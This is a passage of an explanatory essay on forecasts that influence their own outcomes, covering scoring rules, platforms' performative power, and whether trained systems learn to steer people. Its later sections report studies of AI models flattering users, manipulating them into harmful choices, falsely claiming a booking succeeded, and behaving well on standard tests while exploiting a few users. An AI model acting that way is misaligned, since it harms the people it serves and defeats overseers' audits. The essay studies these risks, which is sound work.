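| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Under a strictly proper rule, 0.6 is never the best of the true forecasts, because it lies between the other two. A strictly convex curve is always higher at one of two outer points than at a point between them.

The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 tie under the Brier score, but once false forecasts are allowed, predicting the run scores better. The best forecast on the safe side, about 3 per cent, has a loss of 0.078, while announcing that a run is certain has a loss of 0.054. This is only because the curve comes closer to 1 at the top than to 0 at the bottom. The logarithmic score also favours the run, with a best forecast of about 97 per cent and a resulting probability of about 94 per cent.

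Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, separates two risks, both present here. The forecaster may push the world into a more predictable state that is worse for the people in it, and the forecast may become a poor basis for decisions because its own effects make it inaccurate. The newspaper's forecast is off by only 5.4 points, so the first risk is more serious for depositors.

### Buying near-honesty with extreme stakes

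The formula for the error implies that the error stays small if the rule's curvature is large compared with its slope at every probability. An exponential function has this property. If g(p) = e^(Kp) for some constant K, the slope of g is K times g itself, so the stake divided by the curvature is always 1/K, and the error is at most the influence divided by K. Oesterheld and colleagues use this to prove that for yes-or-no forecasts, and for any known limit on the influence, some strictly proper scoring rule keeps the error as small as the principal likes.

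In the renewal example, K = 40 reduces the error to one percentage point. The forecaster's best report is 61.7 per cent, and 60.7 per cent of the customers renew. This is an improvement on forecasting 80 per cent and getting 68, an error of 12 points.

The drawback of this rule is that the penalty for a given misreport grows by a factor of e^(40d) when the true probability rises by d. The penalty is about 790 times as large at a probability of two thirds as at one half, and about 485 million times as large at three quarters as at one quarter. If a small error costs the forecaster one cent at one quarter, the same error costs nearly five million dollars at three quarters. We couldn't expect a human forecaster to accept such a contract, and a model trained on the rule might learn very little about customers with low probabilities.

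Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no proper scoring rule avoids this. To guarantee an error below some limit, a proper scoring rule must have stakes that vary exponentially in the reciprocal of that limit, even between moderate probabilities such as one quarter and three quarters. Perdomo and colleagues shrink the gap between stable and optimal models in another way, by adding a regularisation term, a penalty that makes the loss more strongly curved. That doesn't help a principal who wants honest probabilities, because the modified rule would no longer be proper and the forecaster would have a reason to misreport even when the forecast had no influence.

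A nearly honest forecaster can also still choose between fixed points. The exponential rule always gives the forecaster a stake in the event happening, so among true forecasts it favours the highest. In the bank-run example with K = 40, the best report is about 93 per cent and the probability of a run becomes about 92 per cent. If the principal instead applies the same rule to the event that there is *no* run, the forecaster reports a run probability of about 9 per cent, which is also nearly right. Both reports would pass a test of accuracy, but the principal's wording of the question determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

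### Three outcomes or more

Many forecasts have more than two possible outcomes. For example, a customer may renew, cancel or move to a cheaper plan. For these cases, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when the principal knows only a limit on the influence.

With three outcomes, a forecast is a point in a triangle, and G is a surface above that triangle. The forecaster can now misreport along a contour line, on which all honest forecasts have the same expected score. In that direction, the curvature of a smooth surface is its steepness multiplied by how sharply the contour bends. The exponential trick needs curvature that is large compared with steepness, so the contours would have to bend sharply everywhere. This is a geometric obstacle, because a contour that encloses a good part of the triangle can't bend sharply along its whole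 length.

To make this precise, the proof draws a circle in the middle of the triangle and takes the contour through the point on the circle where G is highest. The contour encloses the circle and touches it at that point, so a stretch of the contour starting there is nearly straight. The proof then constructs a response in which shifting the report sideways along this stretch moves the true distribution uphill, to where honest forecasts score higher. The shifted report is false, but it scores higher than any report that is close to accurate.

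It is unclear how much error is unavoidable. When influence is weak, the proof shows that any rule allows an error of at least about 0.013 times the influence, while the quadratic score with three outcomes is guaranteed to keep the error within about 0.82 times the influence. The error under the best possible rule could be anywhere between these figures. If it is near the lower one, the theorem rules out a perfect rule but still allows one with very little error.

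Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility result that doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, because they put no limit on how abruptly the world may react to a forecast. In their construction, a correct forecast leads to a situation that is hard to predict, while a certain false forecast leads to an easier one. The forecaster then scores better with the false forecast under essentially any non-constant scoring rule based on the forecast and the outcome. This result is less informative about mild, smooth responses, where the bounds on the error still hold.

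### Salaries and audits

If the score alone can't ensure honesty, the principal might punish false reports directly. Chan models this for yes-or-no forecasts. An expert knows p, the probability the event would have if the forecast had no effect, and how the forecast will change that probability. After the forecast, an audit may detect a misreport, in which case the expert pays a penalty. The chance of detection is zero if the expert reports p and grows with the report's distance from p, according to a smooth measure such as the squared difference.

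Adding such audits to a strictly proper scoring rule does not make a forecaster fully honest, however large the penalty. The expected penalty is lowest when the report equals p, so a very small misreport barely increases it. Unless p is 0, ½ or 1, the gain from steering is roughly proportional to the size of a small misreport, so some misreport always raises the expected score net of the penalty. In the renewal example, an expected penalty equal to the squared difference between the report and p lowers the highest-scoring forecast from 80 to about 63 per cent. Making the penalty ten times as large lowers it to about 60.4 per cent.

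Chan also compared the quadratic and logarithmic scores with the spherical score, another standard strictly proper rule. When the outcome moves away from confident forecasts, as in the election example, the quadratic and spherical scores kept experts' reports closest to p. When the outcome moves towards the forecast, no rule kept them closest for all probabilities. A principal who doesn't know which kind of response to expect has no clear reason to prefer any of the three.

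The solution that works in this model is to pay the expert a fixed salary, whatever the forecast and the outcome, and keep the same audits. Only the expected penalty then depends on the report, so the best report is exactly p. But a constant payment is not strictly proper, and all the incentive comes from an auditor who can tell how far the report is from p. A principal with such an auditor hardly needs the expert. Chan acknowledges that the audit assumes some knowledge of p, that a false forecast may look just as plausible as the true one, and that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. The model also assumes that the expert already knows p, so it leaves out the effort of finding p, which a salary doesn't reward.

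Another problem with using p as the standard of honesty is that p isn't always the fixed point. When the outcome moves towards the forecast, p is the fixed point, so the salaried expert's forecast stays true. In the election example, if a candidate's chance would be 80 per cent without any forecast, the expert reports 80 per cent, some supporters stay at home, and the chance falls to about 69 per cent. A forecast of about 73 per cent would have stayed true, but the audit would penalise the expert for giving it.

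## Which firms can steer customers or markets, and is there evidence that they do?

A forecaster gains more from steering when other people change their behavior more in response. Most forecasters have little effect on anyone, but a company that ranks search results or picks the next video for hundreds of millions of people may have a large effect. Hardt and colleagues proposed *performative power* as a measure of this influence, partly with competition authorities in mind.

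### How much influence does steering need?

Suppose a firm has N participants. Write z(u) for participant u's data as things stand, and z_a(u) for the data that would follow if the firm took action a, such as deploying a different model. Let "dist" be some measure of how far apart two data points are. Performative power is then

$$P = \sup_{a}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u),\,z_a(u))\big]$$

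where "sup" picks out the largest value over the actions open to the firm. In words, it is the largest average change in participants' data that the firm can cause by choosing among its possible actions.

An investigator has to choose the participants, the actions and the distance, but doesn't need to know who the firm's competitors are, what it charges or what it is trying to maximise. For a video site, the participants could be video makers, with the distance measuring changes to their videos, or viewers, with the distance measured in hours spent on one genre. The effect of any single action is a lower bound on P.

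The subscription company that neglects low scorers currently gives every customer a score of 0.6, and 60 per cent renew. Scoring everyone 1 would raise the renewal rate to 76 per cent, and scoring everyone 0 would lower it to 36 per cent. If lowering a score never causes anyone to renew, scoring everyone 0 changes the decisions of 24 customers in a hundred, so P is 0.24.

Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits the gain from steering. Let L be the loss's sensitivity to the data, meaning the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Let θ_SL be the model that ordinary supervised learning would choose from the records of any past deployment. Then

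$$PR(\theta_{SL}) - PR(\theta_{PO}) \le 4\,L\,P$$

The proof compares the learned model with the performatively optimal one in a few steps:

- Every distribution the firm can cause lies within P of the current one, so any two of them lie within 2P of each other.
- Moving the learned model from the old records to the data it causes therefore raises its loss by at most 2LP.
- On the old records, the learned model does at least as well as the optimal model, because that is how the firm chose it.
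- Moving the optimal model from the data it causes back to the old records raises its loss by at most another 2LP.

A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing by steering and can use ordinary learning. The bound is much less useful for a powerful firm. With the Brier score, one customer's decision changes the loss by at most 1, so L is 1 and the subscription company's gain can't exceed 0.96. That limit is far above both the actual gain of 0.008 and 0.25, the most a forecaster who always reports one half can lose. If the scores changed the decision of only one customer in a thousand, the limit would be 0.004, which is low enough to be informative.

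Power doesn't guarantee a gain from steering either. If the company's honest forecast were 0.5 and its scores had the same influence as before, P would be 0.20, but the company couldn't lower its Brier loss by choosing another forecast.

### Outside options, personalisation and competition

Hardt and colleagues study where power comes from using a model in which people change their own features to get a favourable decision. For example, a lender might approve everyone above some credit score, and applicants might be able to raise their scores at a cost without becoming better borrowers. If a loan from this lender is worth $500 to an applicant and the best alternative is worth $400, the applicant will spend at most $100 on a better score. This surplus limits the lender's power, so a lender has none when the alternative is just as good, even if it is a monopoly.

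A lender that learns from applicants' original scores sets the cut-off at the score where half of borrowers repay. Applicants just below it then put effort into raising their scores above it, and the lender approves people it meant to reject. A lender that allows for this raises the cut-off by exactly as much as $100 of effort can raise a score. It then approves the people it originally wanted, so steering makes its decisions more accurate, but at the applicants' expense. The weakest of those approved spend their whole surplus to qualify.

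Personalisation increases a firm's power. A single cut-off mostly affects applicants near it, because people far above or below have no reason to change anything. If the lender can set a separate rule for each applicant, it can push each one as far as their surplus allows, and Hardt and colleagues show that its power then reaches its maximum.

Competition can reduce power to zero with only two firms, much as two sellers of identical goods can compete away their profits in the economist's model of Bertrand competition. The result rests on strong assumptions:

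- Each firm judges applicants on a single number and uses a cut-off.
- The two services are perfect substitutes, and every applicant goes to whichever firm offers the better deal.
- Changing the number costs more the further it moves, without limit, and the chance that an applicant is a good one rises steadily with the number, from 0 to 1.
- A firm gains a fixed amount from each good applicant it accepts and loses the same amount on each bad one, and it never uses a cut-off that loses money overall.
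- The firms use the same cut-off, and neither can do better by changing its own.

Under these conditions both firms end up at the lowest cut-off that doesn't lose money. If one raises its cut-off, its applicants go to the other firm without changing their scores. Lowering it would change people's scores, but the model excludes actions that lose money. The firms' power to steer people is therefore zero partly because of which actions the model allows. A firm could still steer people if its investors were willing to fund losses for a few years, or if its customers found it inconvenient to leave.

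Hardt and colleagues also consider many firms with the same loss function. Each participant responds to one firm, picked at random, but every firm's loss covers the whole population. As the number of firms grows, each one's influence shrinks, and the equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point. If the firms collude, their powers add up and they choose the performative optimum, as a monopoly would. (They might not need a secret agreement, since large investors often own shares in several competitors.)

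In the renewal example, a monopoly's best forecast is 80 per cent. With two independent firms it falls to 65 per cent, and with ten to about 60.7 per cent, close to the honest forecast of 60. It falls only because each firm's loss includes customers who respond to other firms. A small software company that scores only its own customers, and whose customers rarely switch, has as much influence over them as a monopoly would, so its best forecast is still 80 per cent, however small its market share.

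### Selling predictions and then making them come true

The companies in these models steer through their choice of predictive model. A platform can also act on people directly, like the one that adjusts drivers' notifications to match its forecasts. Shmueli and Tafti work out how this changes the prediction error.

For drivers with the same features, the expected squared error without interference is

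$$\sigma^2 + b^2 + v$$

The terms are the noise, the squared bias and the variance, where the bias b is the drivers' true average minus the model's average prediction. If the platform pushes the drivers, the error becomes

$$\tilde\sigma^2 + (c+b)^2 + v$$

where c is the average effect of the pushing and σ̃² is the noise that remains. The platform can now cancel the model's bias by choosing c = −b, and it can shrink the noise by making drivers behave more alike. It can't remove v, and if v is large the pushes themselves may be erratic, because they aim at unstable predictions.

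Suppose some drivers use the app for an average of 10 minutes a day at the wheel, and the model predicts 14 on average. With a noise variance of 9 and v = 1, the expected squared error is 9 + 16 + 1 = 26. If extra notifications raise average use to 14 minutes and cut the noise variance to 4, the error falls to 5, even though the model hasn't improved and the drivers are less safe.

An insurer that sees the error of 5 in a trial may buy the predictions, but the error will be 26 if it applies them to drivers who received no extra notifications. The insurer can't calculate this from the trial without knowing the bias and the effect of the notifications. Shmueli and Tafti add that the insurer's own A/B tests are unlikely to help, because random assignment puts similar numbers of drivers who received extra notifications in both groups, so the effect cancels when the insurer compares them. The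 insurer would need the error for drivers without extra notifications, and only the platform can supply it.

Google Analytics gives businesses forecasts of whether a visitor to their site or app will buy something, or stop visiting, in the next seven days. When Facebook offered advertisers predictions of customer loyalty, the law professor Frank Pasquale worried that the company would have "a financial interest in making it true". Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that platforms steer customers to make predictions come true. They show that the strategy would work and would be hard for a buyer to detect.

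### What experiments have measured

Researchers have mostly measured whether firms can move people's behavior. A firm with this ability may not profit from using it, and even if it does, it may not care whether people become more predictable.

Hardt and colleagues suggest a way to estimate performative power from existing studies, called *discrete display design*. Many platforms put items in ordered slots, and a small change in the scores can swap the top two. If what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another viewer does, the effect of the swap on clicks is a lower bound on performative power. They apply this to a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, who compared adverts that narrowly won the first slot with adverts that narrowly missed it. Being in the first slot added only 4.8 clicks per thousand showings, though that is about a fifth of the click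 rate in the second slot.

The order of ordinary search results has a much larger effect on clicks. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search pages before they appeared. Over five months, 85 people used it for their everyday searches, producing 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all of them on Google. The top result normally received 43 per cent of clicks. Its share fell to 24 per cent when the extension swapped it with the second result, and to about 16 per cent when it was swapped with the third. On searches where Google shows a shopping box, adverts, boxes and a drop of one place together reduced the top result's clicks by about two thirds.

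The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a drop of two places in the United Kingdom, and an effect this large is unlikely to vanish in another sample. The experiment also illustrated stability. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so a search engine that ranked results by their clicks would probably keep any of these orders. Google's order did contain some information, because its top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there.

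These numbers don't measure how much a firm gains by steering. The theorem's upper limit on that gain depends on the firm's full power, and an experiment that tests a few rearrangements gives only a lower bound on that power.

Feed algorithms can change users' political views as well as what they click. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them finished the study. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but had no detectable effect on which party they supported. Switching users from the algorithmic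 feed to the chronological one did not produce a comparable change in the opposite direction.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by the fact that people began following conservative activists while the algorithm was on and kept following them afterwards. The two groups had chosen their original feeds themselves, so they may also have differed in other ways. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, feeds violate the usual assumption that a model always leads to the same data, whatever came before it. An investigator who measured X's power only by switching the algorithm off would find almost none.

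The best evidence that influence can outlast its cause comes from a campaign encouraging people to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large Chinese short-video platform that gave extra weight to clips of celebrities telling viewers to get some sleep between one and five in the morning. The platform assigned users at random for a week in 2022, and the researchers analysed 200,000 of them. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent in the treated group and total use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

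They think the clips revealed more demand for celebrity videos than the recommender had estimated, so it began supplying more. The effect is surprisingly large, given that the platform boosted at most one clip per person and only 18 per cent of the treated group received one. Its direction matters more here than its exact size, because the campaign increased the behavior it was supposed to reduce. A change in what users do is therefore weak evidence of what a firm was trying to achieve.

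### Profit, and the motive of making people predictable

It is harder to show that firms profit from this influence. The short-video platform earns money from adverts, virtual gifts and sales commissions, which all depend on how much people use the app. The sleep campaign therefore probably raised revenue, but Luo and colleagues' results on use don't show by how much.

Google is a clearer case of a firm using its influence in ways that served its commercial interests. In 2017 the European Commission fined its parent company €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. Google had pushed rival services down the page, often by several places, while showing its own in a prominent box. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate that if a rival gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, and 70 per cent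 of those come when it is among the top two results, small changes to the page could redirect about 30 per cent of its total traffic. By demoting rivals, Google stood to gain visitors for its own service, whether or not its forecasts of their clicks improved.

Firms can also profit mainly by learning what people like. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the old recommender while the other received every improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), another study of Netflix, attributes most of the extra viewing caused by recommendations to good targeting rather than to titles simply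 being on the screen. Both studies have authors who worked for Netflix.

Targeting can be a form of influence, even when it looks like learning. Aridor and colleagues describe earlier improvements as better targeting of the users whose viewing rises most in response to a recommendation. A system that selects these users can change what they watch without changing their tastes. But extra viewing does not necessarily earn a subscription service more money unless it attracts customers or keeps them from leaving.

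None of these experiments shows that a firm moves behavior in order to make it predictable. The Netflix result is weak evidence against the idea that a platform makes viewers predictable by steering them all towards the same few hits. But viewers can also become easier to predict by settling into niches, which the experiment didn't measure.

The short-video platform's ranking formula suggests a different motive. The platform predicts how long a user will watch each video and whether the user will like or share it, then combines these predictions using weights that reflect its business goals. Accurate predictions help it find videos people will watch, but the formula gives no bonus for predictable users. A platform that sells its forecasts, as in Shmueli and Tafti's example, has a more direct reason to want users to be predictable.

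A platform could test whether its recommendations make people more predictable by keeping a random group of users on a simple feed and comparing forecast errors between the groups. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the platform meant to steer people, because people follow better suggestions more often, and this alone makes their choices easier to forecast. To establish the motive, an investigator would need to know what the firm rewarded its systems for and which experiments it ran. According to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), outsiders don't know how platforms design their own experiments. For now, a competition authority that can demand internal documents is better placed to establish the motive than an academic who collects data through a browser extension.

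## Will a trained system steer if nobody asked it to?

A model could steer customers without anyone at the firm wanting it to, so the firm's internal documents might show no motive. Engineers who reward a model for small errors don't specify how it should reduce them. But even if the objective rewards steering, the model may never learn to do it. Ordinary supervised training uses records of what has already happened, which don't show how people would have responded to a different forecast.

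### An incentive that training leaves out

Suppose the subscription company trains its model on last month's records, uses it for a month, and then trains it again on the new records. Each time, the training algorithm calculates the pull towards the truth, 2(p − f), and leaves out the steering incentive, f′(p)(1 − 2p). If the company starts with the exaggerated forecast of 0.80, 68 per cent of customers renew, and retraining lowers the forecast to 0.68. The next month 63.2 per cent renew, then 61.3 per cent, and the forecast settles at the honest 0.60. The expected Brier loss rises from 0.232 to 0.240 along the way, but nothing in the training procedure connects the rise with the change in the forecast. (Developers who simulate the customers' response can leave it out on purpose, with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the outcomes as constants.)

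*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced terms for this situation. An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the model is too small, there is too little data, or other incentives are stronger.

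Suppose a news site's recommender predicts clicks. If some readers are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive away the difficult ones. An algorithm that learns only from whether the current reader clicked can't respond to this incentive, because it gets no information about who comes back.

Researchers routinely hide another incentive, the one to memorise test answers, by keeping those answers out of the training data. A model would still score better if it memorised them, and a leak would reveal the incentive. Krueger and colleagues worried that a change of training method could likewise reveal an incentive to steer, even if the developers kept the same measure of error. They also distinguish hiding an incentive from forbidding the behavior. A recommender with no incentive to change its readers may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer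 that to a recommender with an incentive to keep readers as they are, since people also change their minds after hearing good arguments.

### Copying the best performers

In their simplest experiment, a learner forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, and is scored on squared error. The best forecast of each number is zero. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no noise in the next round. This adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the other number's whole variance from the error later, so with a variance of 1 the reduction is four times the increase. Learners trained by plain gradient descent almost always forecast zero anyway, as intended.

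Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals it scores them, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Many of these learners forecast above 0.5, especially in large populations with short intervals. Gradient descent still pushed each learner's forecast towards zero, but a learner that happened to forecast high faced less noise in the next round, so its score improved and the algorithm copied it.

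In a second experiment, each learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting added ½ to the current reward and subtracted 1 from the next. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so it should have learned to defect. With population-based training, many learners cooperated instead, even when selection took place after every round. A learner that switches to defecting does well for one round but then scores ½ less than steady cooperators, so selection tends to remove it. Without selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward from each move, still failed to learn to defect in 10 of 30 runs. That result is weaker because every learner defected unless the researchers gave it an artificial first memory and starting position.

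The experiment closest to a real product was a simulated news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click. Putting an article at the top increased that type of user's interest in its topic, and users who were more interested in the top article became more likely to return. In 20 trials, Krueger and colleagues compared 20 learners trained normally with 20 that also went through selection for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and made those interests change more overall.

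The simulation produces some drift under any training method, and the audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared learners at equal accuracy. Learners that had gone through selection caused more drift than the others above 60 per cent accuracy and less below it. The researchers concluded that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. That may be right, but a learner can also become highly accurate because its audience has already narrowed, and the comparison doesn't show which came first.

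They proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. If a learner makes its environment easier to predict, the next learner there gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the one that steered. In the two simple tests, this reduced steering almost to the level of plain training, although populations of ten learners with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In the recommender, it had no significant effect on the drift that selection caused. The copies had diverged, so a good recommendation in one could be a bad one in another.

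Swapping has a more basic limitation for the subscription company. It works when a learner's current actions benefit it later, but a renewal forecast of 0.80 reduces the error on the same customers who received it. The model would keep that advantage even if the company moved it to new customers every month.

### Search, generalisation and other routes

Hudson lists four ways a forecaster could start to steer even if its developers never ran a learning signal through the effects of its forecasts. One is selection, which Hudson takes to include population-based training and economic competition.

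A model might also steer through internal search, by considering several forecasts, estimating what would follow from each, and reporting the one with the best expected score. Hudson gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without the extra care and 20 per cent with it. Ordinary retraining never settles on a forecast for these patients. A forecast of 90 per cent brings extra care and a death rate of 20 per cent, so the next forecast is 20 per cent, the extra care stops, and the death rate returns to 90 per cent. A model that searched for the best score would forecast exactly 70 per cent. The patients would get no extra care, and the expected Brier loss would be 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast that triggered the care.

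Developers might build in such a search, or training might produce one. Training on historical data neither encourages nor discourages it, because a forecast can't change an outcome that has already happened, so the honest report has the best expected score. A model that reports its beliefs and a model that searches for the best score would therefore give the same answers throughout training. Their answers would differ only once the forecasts could influence outcomes.

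This is Hudson's generalisation route. The developers train the model on history alone, then deploy it somewhere it can affect the outcome, and it may use its knowledge of that influence. Supervised training doesn't prevent this, because the steering begins after training has finished. It also gives no particular reason to expect the score-seeking model rather than the honest one. How likely the model is to steer depends on what goal, if any, it acquires from being rewarded for accuracy, which the mathematics of scoring rules doesn't determine.

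The remaining route is that developers might build powerful models without gradient-based updates, for example through an evolutionary search that scores whole models after deployment. Hudson also ran experiments in which forecasters learned to influence a decision, but the training deliberately passed the learning signal through that decision, so the experiments don't show steering that nobody asked for.

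### A/B tests as the selection step

A company can select among models without population-based training. An A/B test can favour steering even if every version of the model learned only from past records. If the company keeps the winner of such a test at each release, it does by hand much of what population-based training does when it copies the best performers.

This only works if the versions differ, and small differences are hard to detect. The company would need about 5,500 customers in each group to distinguish a forecast of 0.80 from the honest 0.60, but about 140,000 to distinguish 0.61 from 0.60 just as reliably. A small software firm would mostly be choosing versions based on noise. A platform with hundreds of millions of users could detect such small differences and build on them with each release.

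An experiment by Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, shows how observed accuracy can mislead whoever does the selecting. They told 201 people that an AI system had predicted whether they would take one box or both. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if the prediction was "one box" and nothing if it was "both". There was no predictor, and one group always got the prediction "one box" while the other always got "both". Over five rounds, overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because people changed their behavior.

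The whole increase came from the group whose prediction was "both", in which 69.4 per cent of people took both boxes by the last round. An A/B test for accuracy would have kept that version, which left the box empty every time. The participants may mostly have been learning that taking both boxes always pays a dollar more, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of believing the prediction. But someone who looked only at accuracy would think the system had improved.

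Competition between firms could have the same effect, but more slowly. If insurers buy driver forecasts from whichever platform has the smallest error, platforms whose notifications happen to make drivers predictable will win contracts, and other platforms may copy their methods. But buyers also care about price, service and reputation, so competition probably selects for accuracy much less strictly than population-based training does.

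### Systems rewarded for approval

The clearest commercial case of this kind of selection involves training on user approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the model more agreeable. Before the release, some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the A/B tests looked good and the company released the update.

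*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many versions of the update, narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. According to four employees, one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI released HH. It later went back to a version called GG, which was also too flattering, according to the company's chief executive.

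Much of this could be the model learning what users already liked. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. A model can please people who enjoy flattery without changing them first. But daily return measures later behavior, so selecting on it can also reward a model for making people more attached to it.

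As part of its response, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. This could help, since people may tire of flattery or regret the advice they got. But it also leaves more time for a model's influence on users to affect its score. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop of reinforcement learning, the learners cooperated with their future selves only if that loop counted rewards from more than one round.

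A chatbot can also learn to steer users without any A/B test. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on ratings from simulated users. Their method makes well-rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. It needs no formula for how the user reacts, because the rating already includes the reaction. So the argument that training never passes a signal through the world's response doesn't apply to this kind of training.

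In one setting, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decides, and rates the chatbot afterwards. The simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This is steering in the strict sense, because the chatbot increased its reward by changing what users did. In another setting, a travel-booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to tell users that it had made the booking.

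The problem persisted even when only 2 per cent of users in therapy-like conversations would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and treated everyone else properly. Training didn't change its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. This would make any system that steers very hard to audit, because a large change in a small group hardly affects an average.

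The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data made little difference, even when it was three quarters of the training data, though it made the model look safer on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter didn't catch as easily.

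All these users were language models, and their instructions made some of them easy to exploit. The experiments show that a model can learn to exploit such weaknesses within a few rounds of a common form of training, but not how often real people would reward the same behavior. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two. Williams and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2023 that found recommenders have similar incentives to influence users for the sake of their feedback. The sleep campaign on the Chinese short-video platform is evidence from real users that a recommender rewarded for engagement can increase it by accident.

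None of these systems was rewarded for accurate predictions. A chatbot trained for approval is rewarded for pleasing the user, regardless of how predictable the user is, while a forecaster trained for accuracy gains when the outcome's probability moves away from 50%, regardless of whether anyone is pleased. The chatbot evidence shows that systems trained on feedback can learn to find and exploit influence over people, but it doesn't show that forecasters have had any influence to exploit.

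### Systems rewarded for accurate forecasts

Several groups now use the scoring rules from the earlier examples to train language models to forecast events. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model with its negative Brier score. *Future-as-Label* (2026) used a logarithmic score. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used the Brier score to train a model that looks for its own evidence, on more than 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket. They blocked information published after each question's cut-off date. Because the questions had already been settled, a forecast made in training could not affect the answer, which leaves later selection or generalisation as the likely routes to steering.

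*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to the situation in which steering could be rewarded. Every evening it gives a model up to 500 questions about the next day, such as how hot it will be in Dallas. The model searches the web and gives a probability. A day later the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model. Over eight days, three small models became more accurate and better calibrated. The outcomes come after the forecasts, but the models can only run searches and submit a number, which the system stores until the next day, so the forecasts have no obvious way to affect what happens.

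The update rule would probably hide a steering incentive even if the system published its forecasts. For each question, it samples four forecasts, scores them against the same outcome and compares their rewards. For example, the forecasts might be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for one customer's renewal, with only the 0.8 shown to the account manager. If the customer renews, the update favours the highest forecast, and if not, the lowest. The 0.8 forecast gets no extra credit for making renewal more likely, because the renewal also counts towards the other three forecasts' rewards.

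If the company instead sends each forecast to a different but similar customer, each forecast has its own outcome, and over many customers 0.8 earns a better average reward than 0.6. The same form of reinforcement learning would then find the exaggerated forecast without an A/B test or a search inside the model. So a developer could make training respond to this incentive through a seemingly minor decision about how to collect feedback.

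There seems to be no direct test of whether a language model trained for forecasting accuracy steers outcomes when it can. The closest is still Krueger and colleagues' toy simulation from 2020, of a recommender selected for accuracy. Exaggerated forecasts from today's models wouldn't establish steering, because, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent through overfitting alone.

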